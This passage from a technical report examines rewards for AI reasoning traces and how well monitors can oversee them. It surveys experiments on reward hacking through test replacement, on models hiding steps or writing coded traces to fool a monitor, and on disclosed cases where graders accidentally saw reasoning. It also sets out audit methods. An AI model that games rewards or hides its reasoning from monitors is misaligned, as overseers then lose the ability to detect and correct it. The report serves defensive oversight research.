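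### Rewarding the monitor's accuracy instead

A developer who wants to help a monitor could reward the model whenever the monitor reaches the right verdict. Anwar and colleagues tried this in their first paper as a benchmark for the information reward. The model received +1 if the monitor's verdict on the trace matched the truth about the output, and −1 if it didn't. Cheating fell to 5.5% on the Python task, 0.7% in mathematics and 6.3% in Lean. In Lean, this was much better than the information reward's 25.8%.

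The drawback is that someone has to know the truth about every output. A developer with that knowledge could instead remove the flaw from the task reward, which worked about equally well on all three tasks. Labels also exist only for misbehaviour that somebody has thought of, whereas the information reward covers the whole output. Anwar and colleagues add that earlier attempts to reward monitor accuracy had brought small and inconsistent gains, possibly because a right-or-wrong verdict gives the model little guidance on how to change its trace.

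The disclosure reward that Fu and colleagues tested used a language model's judgements instead of exact labels. Their results vary too much between models to be conclusive. With one of the three monitors, the more conservative of their two scores rose by 25 points for Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.07 points for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The gains extended to monitors not used in training, which is some evidence against the possibility that a model learns only to satisfy one judge.

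The two approaches distort behaviour in different ways. Fu and colleagues' reward encourages the model to give in to the planted pressure, whereas the information reward does not favour any particular action. But the model gets no information reward on a task where its output never varies, so this reward slightly encourages variety for its own sake.

### Copying the answer

The easiest way to make an output predictable is to write it in the trace first. A Sokoban agent could end every trace with "so the action is down, right". That would be harmless but useless, because a monitor could read the same thing in the action.

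In the first paper's experiments, the complete output appeared in 76% of the mathematics traces, compared with 84% for models trained on the flawless reward, since people and models both tend to end a derivation with the answer. In Lean, the share of traces containing it rose from 0% to 53%. Much of this looks like drafting, because the model often wrote a candidate translation about halfway through its trace and corrected itself in 4.8% of attempts, compared with 0.5% under the flawless reward.

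The repaired coding models copied part of their output in 35% of traces, but this copying accounts for little of the benefit. When Anwar and colleagues deleted the copied passages and ran the monitor again, it still caught 35.6% of the cheats, compared with 37.4% before.

Anwar and colleagues tested whether describing the reward to a model makes it copy the answer into its reasoning more often, using gpt-oss-120b on science questions. Under an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of traces contained the answer at least twice. The share rose to 55.1% with a prompt stating that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and to 26.0% with a prompt explaining the formula and how to exploit it. One trace included the sentence "That yields high MI." Yet the information estimate rose only from 0.051 to 0.064 and 0.058, respectively. Copying has little effect because the reward compares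 traces within a group. If most attempts reach the same answer, the answer is predictable from any of their traces, and repeating it adds nothing.

To exploit the reward effectively, a model would have to vary its outputs and state each variation in its trace, for instance by choosing variable names at random and listing them. Anwar and colleagues found almost no increase in variety in this test, but it lasted 500 training steps, and a longer run would give a model more chances to find this strategy.

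### Private codes

The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so a trace in a code that only the model understands would earn as much reward as one in plain English. Anwar and colleagues built a task to encourage such coded reasoning. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters had to solve simple equations while leading a monitor to predict that it would get them wrong.

Without the information reward, the model did some steps without writing them in its trace. The monitor rejected almost every trace, but the model still solved nearly 60% of the equations. With the information reward, one of five models stopped trying to fool the monitor and explained its work in full. Three wrote out more of their steps but sometimes included mistakes that they ignored when giving the answer, which amounts to a weak code. The last wrote traces that the monitor couldn't read and got by far the highest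 information score, but it lost most of its ability to solve the equations.

A 7-billion-parameter model didn't face the same trade-off, because it could both solve the equations and fool the monitor almost completely. With the information reward, the monitor still wrongly rejected 80% of the model's traces. The information reward restored nearly all of the monitor's accuracy only when the monitor's prompt also warned about missing steps.

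The reward discourages a model from omitting information from its reasoning, but doesn't itself discourage encoding it. The limit on changed outputs does discourage a new code. Computing the reward with a different model's probabilities could also help, since that model couldn't read the code either, but Anwar and colleagues haven't tried this. The collapse of the 3-billion-parameter model is only mildly reassuring, because a more capable model might use a code without losing accuracy.

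### From single responses to agents

All of these experiments used one trace followed by one output. A language-model agent writes a new trace on every turn, and after the first turn its attempts are usually in different states. The estimator needs several traces for the same situation, so a developer would have to sample alternative traces at each state and score every action under each trace. Anwar and colleagues name this extra computation as an obstacle to using the method on agents that take many steps.

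The settings also need tuning for each model. The information estimate was almost a hundred times smaller for a DeepSeek model than for Qwen, so the DeepSeek model needed a much larger multiplier. When the cap was set too high, a 3-billion-parameter model earned the information reward with degenerate outputs and no longer even cheated successfully.

### Models that don't need to write their reasoning down

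A model can earn the information reward without using its trace to reason. It might compute an answer internally, then write a trace that contains the answer and a plausible argument for it. The trace would predict the output well but provide little information about how the model reached it.

The reward seems to make models rely more on their traces in some tasks but not others. Anwar and colleagues cut traces short to see how much the outcome changed. After training, the traces had more influence on the outcome for the coding and product-defect tasks but not for the harmful requests, although the monitor's predictions had improved there.

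The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues (November 2026), in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that this ability closely follows improvements in pretraining, which takes place before any of the rewards in this report are applied. If so, a reward on reasoning can't remove the ability, and can at most encourage a model to keep writing down what it could have worked out silently.

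The Institute also found that recent models are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. To test whether their repair stage adds to this skill, Anwar and colleagues told models to follow rules about how to write their traces. The repair stage made little difference. After an adjustment for length, the compressed model complied 6.1% of the time and two repaired versions complied 6.0% and 7.0% of the time.

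## Testing whether a reward has distorted behaviour

A rising reward curve looks the same whether an agent is getting better at the task or better at meeting the grader's criteria. To tell these apart, a developer needs measurements that the reward doesn't include and training runs that differ in only one respect. The checks below are ordered so that later ones can use measurements and runs from earlier ones.

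### Keep a separate measure of success

Before training starts, the developer should choose a measure of success that isn't part of the reward. For a coding agent, this could be hidden tests that run where the agent's program can't alter them. The measure also needs its own answer parser, so that learning to produce the expected tags doesn't count as success. Distortion shows up when the reward rises while the separate measure stalls or falls. For example, format-only training perfected a small model's tags but ruined its arithmetic.

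The measure is informative only while nobody optimises against it. If a developer keeps adjusting the reward until the hidden tests look good, those tests have become part of the training. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview describes a way to avoid this. The company uses its audits and its monitoring of training and deployment as a final test, and doesn't train on them or develop fixes against them. When they reveal a problem, it builds a small fixed evaluation that recreates the problem and develops the fix against that evaluation. The training data for the fix come from a third source.

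### Train with and without the term and the loophole

A change in behaviour might come from the added reward term or from a flaw in the task reward. Four kinds of training run separate the two:

| Added term | Loophole closed | Loophole open |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | How well the agent learns from a sound task reward | How often it cheats if nothing discourages it |
| Present | What the term costs when there is nothing to exploit | Whether the term reduces cheating, and whether the agent still learns the task |

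If the reward term lowers true success even with the loophole closed, it is harming the agent's performance directly. Developers often don't know where their loopholes are, so they may have to add one deliberately, much as Yan and Hewitt did by pairing a correct reward with a flawed one.

A benchmark from December 2025 used a deliberate loophole to compare ways of preventing reward hacking. Qwen3-4B was trained on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. The training code scored each program by calling a function that held the tests. The prompt included the function's name, but not the fact that a program could replace the tests by defining its own function with that name. A program counted as a hack if it passed its own tests but failed the real ones.

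Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. With the loophole open, it learned to exploit it after 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps, and by the end about 79% of its answers on the evaluation problems were hacks. Another 14% were correct programs that also replaced the tests, which a correctness check alone would have missed. With the loophole closed, the hack rate stayed near zero.

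The researchers then left the loophole open and tried to stop the hacking. A *penalty* lowered the reward of any attempt that a monitor flagged, while *screening* left flagged attempts out of the training update. The monitor was the real test results, a deliberately less accurate version of them, a probe (a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input) or a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They also tried *inoculation prompting*, which presents the hack as acceptable in the training prompts so that the model is less likely to hack when given ordinary prompts.

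| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Penalty, real test results | About 0% hacks, and more problems solved than with the loophole closed |
| Screening, real test results | 0.9% hacks, and more problems solved than with the loophole closed |
| Penalty, test results made 90% accurate | 15% hacks on average, all from one run |
| Penalty, probe | 0% hacks |
| Screening, probe | One run learned to hack |
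| Penalty, language model | Some protection from hacking, but much less learned about coding |
| Screening, language model | Two runs out of three learned to hack, and the model learned much less about coding |
| Inoculation prompting | Anything from little hacking to almost constant hacking |

The language-model monitor shows why the run with the loophole closed is necessary. The monitor caught 85% to 95% of the hacks, but it also flagged so many legitimate programs that its accuracy during training was only about 50%. A developer who looked only at the hack rate might have been satisfied, and would have missed how much the penalty held back learning.

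It is less clear why the runs with a perfect monitor did better than the run with no loophole. The researchers suggest that even without a loophole, the model may make useless attempts to replace the tests, or something similar. Adding the penalty to a run with a closed loophole would help to check this. They also found that screening removed the successful hacks from training while attempts to hack kept growing, so a developer should count attempts separately. (The researchers had switched off the model's reasoning mode, so these results concern penalties on programs, not on traces.)

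### Repeat each run with several seeds

Most of the benchmark's runs ended with either almost no hacking or a hack rate of 40% to 60%. The 15% average in the table is far from the result of any of the three runs behind it, because only one of them learned to hack, and that run must have reached about 45%.

A developer who trained a single agent with that monitor would probably have seen no problem. If each run has a one-in-three chance of going wrong, three runs will all look clean 30% of the time, and eight runs will all look clean 4% of the time. Three clean runs are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 63%. The developer should examine every run separately and treat one bad run as a finding, even if the average looks acceptable.

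The monitor also needs repeated checks. In runs where the model learned to hack, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points over training, while in the other runs it fell slightly or rose. The models may have been learning to evade the monitor, but there were too few runs with hacking to be sure.

### Match the length of the reasoning

A reward for reasoning often changes how much the agent writes, and extra text can help regardless of its content, because each token gives the model another round of computation. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview benefits slightly even when a meaningless counting sequence replaces its reasoning. So if success rises after a developer starts rewarding careful reasoning, the improvement may come entirely from the extra text.

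A developer can check whether a reward does more than lengthen traces by comparing it with a control run that rewards only length, tuned until its traces are equally long. If the control does equally well, the developer has no evidence that the rest of the reward contributes anything. The information reward that Anwar and colleagues tested passed this check, because a monitor caught far more cheats with it than with a length reward that produced traces of the same length.

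To test whether the exact wording of a reasoning trace matters, researchers can replace the trace with a paraphrase and let the model continue from there. Anthropic found that this didn't hurt Mythos Preview's performance on mathematics problems, so in that domain the model wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. If paraphrasing caused a large drop in performance after training with a new reward, that would suggest the model had learned to encode information in its wording.

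### Score the same attempts with the reasoning hidden

In the next check, the grader scores each saved attempt twice, once with the trace visible and once without it. If the grader is meant to judge only the final program, any consistent difference between the two scores means that the trace is affecting the reward. The check needs only saved attempts, so a developer can run it before a long training run and repeat it afterwards.

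If the developer does want to reward the trace, replacing a sound trace with padding, or with a sound trace about a different puzzle, should lower the score. If it doesn't, the agent can earn the reward with stock phrases.

Language-model graders are also inconsistent. The developer can measure how much their scores vary by comparing two graders that both lack the trace and have slightly different prompts. In its review of OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning, discussed below, Redwood Research suggests reporting the average difference between scores with and without the trace, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. The size of individual differences also matters, because a grader that adds a point for confident traces and deducts one for honest doubts could have an average difference of zero.

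### Test outside the training tasks

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both habits earn the same reward on the training levels, so a tester can only tell them apart by putting the coin somewhere else.

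An agent could similarly learn to write down its plans only in the kinds of task where training rewarded this. The new tasks should therefore include different loopholes, different graders and situations where traces have never been rewarded. If true success or the usefulness of the traces drops sharply on these tasks, the agent has learned something narrower than the developer wanted.

A developer can measure how useful a trace is for oversight by comparing how much misbehaviour a monitor catches from the agent's actions alone with how much it catches from the actions and the trace together. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls this difference *uplift*. If uplift shrinks after training, the trace has become less informative, even if the monitor still catches most misbehaviour from the actions.

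Developers can use published evaluations for some of these tests. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three kinds. The first tests whether a monitor can detect the influence of a change to the prompt, the second whether it can identify how the model reached its answer, and the third whether it can identify a property of the output. Their score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheats and clears 90% of honest attempts scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released the scoring code, most of the datasets and a method for filtering out test cases that are mostly noise.

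### When companies graded reasoning by accident

Two leading companies have accidentally rewarded reasoning. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that language models grading its reinforcement learning had been able to read the reasoning traces of the models in training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI discovered the problem when it ran a new system for detecting such exposure automatically on past training. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed a draft of the disclosure, graders with access to the traces had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories.

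OpenAI checked for damage in two main ways. It compared graders that could and couldn't see the reasoning, and found no easily measurable effect on the rewards. It also applied the monitorability score described above, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect on the score.

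In April 2026, Anthropic reported a larger exposure, in which a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. In some cases this code included preference models, which score how good a response is. The error was confined to computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave no percentages for them at the time.

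Anthropic published new estimates in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi describes them as lower bounds and quotes them as 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously thought nearly all the leaks were fixed, but then found more.

A simple audit could have caught the largest leak. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of all examples contain reasoning, the audit has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing the leak. If only 0.2% do, that chance rises to 82%. Redwood mentions an earlier error in Opus 4.6's training that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. For leaks that small, it suggests an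 automated test that changes only the reasoning in many attempts and checks whether the reward changes.

It is hard to tell how the exposure affected Anthropic's models. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate in transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic said it didn't know whether the exposure had significantly affected the model's reasoning. By August, thezvi reports, it believed the exposure had substantially damaged monitorability, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

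But Mythos Preview also differed from its predecessors in many other ways. It was much more capable, and its early training used transcripts from older Claude models, whose line goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. In its November 2026 study of monitorability, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both make models better at controlling what appears in their traces. Comparing successive models can't separate these causes, but repeating the training with only the exposure removed could. An easier test, along the lines a reader of Redwood's post suggested, would be to compare behaviour on the three affected kinds of task with behaviour on ordinary software work, though habits learned in one could spread to the other.

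### What OpenAI's checks could have missed

Redwood's reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the disclosure had raised. The two checks ruled out the possibility that the graders had reacted strongly to the reasoning and done obvious damage. OpenAI had also run experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning. All but one of them exposed more samples than the training of any affected released model had, and the trace properties that OpenAI measured didn't change substantially.

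The remaining doubt is about effects that are rare but consistent. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the trajectories whose reasoning the graders could see, and that the graders marked down those trajectories and no others. The share of all trajectories affected would be

$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review prints a figure ten times larger, which is a slip. The larger figure fits its other example, in which the reasoning changes the grader's score 1% of the time.)

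Even such a small share can be a lot of training. The reviewer guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, in which case the penalised trajectories would contain about 150 million tokens. That might be enough for the model to learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning. The reviewer thought that 1.5 in 10,000 of OpenAI's training could exceed the amount in almost any published experiment on how fast monitorability declines. The corrected share is a tenth of that, which weakens the comparison, but nobody knows how much of this kind of pressure it takes to change a model's traces.

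Neither of OpenAI's main checks would have detected this. The first found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. Redwood's reviewer thinks it plausible that the two graders without access disagreed 3% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4%, OpenAI would need about 5,300 attempts for each pair of graders. The rise in the example is only 0.1 percentage points, so detecting it would take about 460,000 attempts per pair. The second check, the monitorability score, would miss the change because the rest of the model's reasoning would stay the same.

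A targeted version of the grader test would be much more sensitive. The developer could add a sentence about wanting power to each of a few hundred ordinary traces and check whether the scores fell. This test doesn't depend on how often the model writes such sentences by itself, but it covers only the kinds of admission that the developer thinks to insert.

The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the exposure had suppressed signs of misaligned goals. Even if it had, an attempt to do damage would probably still be visible in the model's reasoning. The main loss would be evidence about the model's goals.

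OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered the power-seeking example unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons. The scale of the training is also commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't calculate how much pressure the graders applied. Davies and Bearman found a similar problem across the industry. They recommend five indicators of monitorability, including uplift and the share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five. Davies and Bearman propose that evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification body, repeat the audit with deeper access.

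### Which test suits which reward

A developer with a limited budget can start with the distortion that each kind of reward is most likely to cause:

| Reward term | Likeliest distortion | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | Traces shrink, turn generic or leave out what the agent is doing | Truncation and matching tests before and after training; a monitor's catch rate on a planted loophole |
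| Format reward | Stock text fills the tags, or the real reasoning moves outside them | A second parser for answers; a search for reasoning in the whole output |
| Reward for length or step phrases | Padding | True success compared with a run without the term; truncation |
| Length penalty | The agent drops reasoning that it or a reader needs | Accuracy on harder tasks; a completeness score for traces |
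| Step scores from a trained model | Safe remarks replace the solution | An independent check of final answers; a count of steps |
| Judge's score, paid only for correct answers | Checks and explanations that play no part in finding the answer | Truncation; a different judge; a length-matched control |
| Bonus per turn or tool call | Unnecessary turns and calls | Calls per solved task; deleting the results to see whether the answer changes |
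| Reward for accurate descriptions or predictions | Stock sentences, or a preference for predictable situations | A program that compares statements with the true state; success on unseen tasks |
| Penalty for admitting to cheating | Silent cheating | Hidden tests that count cheats without reading the trace |
| Reward for disclosure | The agent gives in to pressure so that it can disclose it | The rate of giving in, before and after training |
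| Reward for reasoning that predicts the action | Copied outputs, needless variety, or a switch to behaviour that is easier to explain | Monitoring with copied text deleted; variety of outputs; true success |
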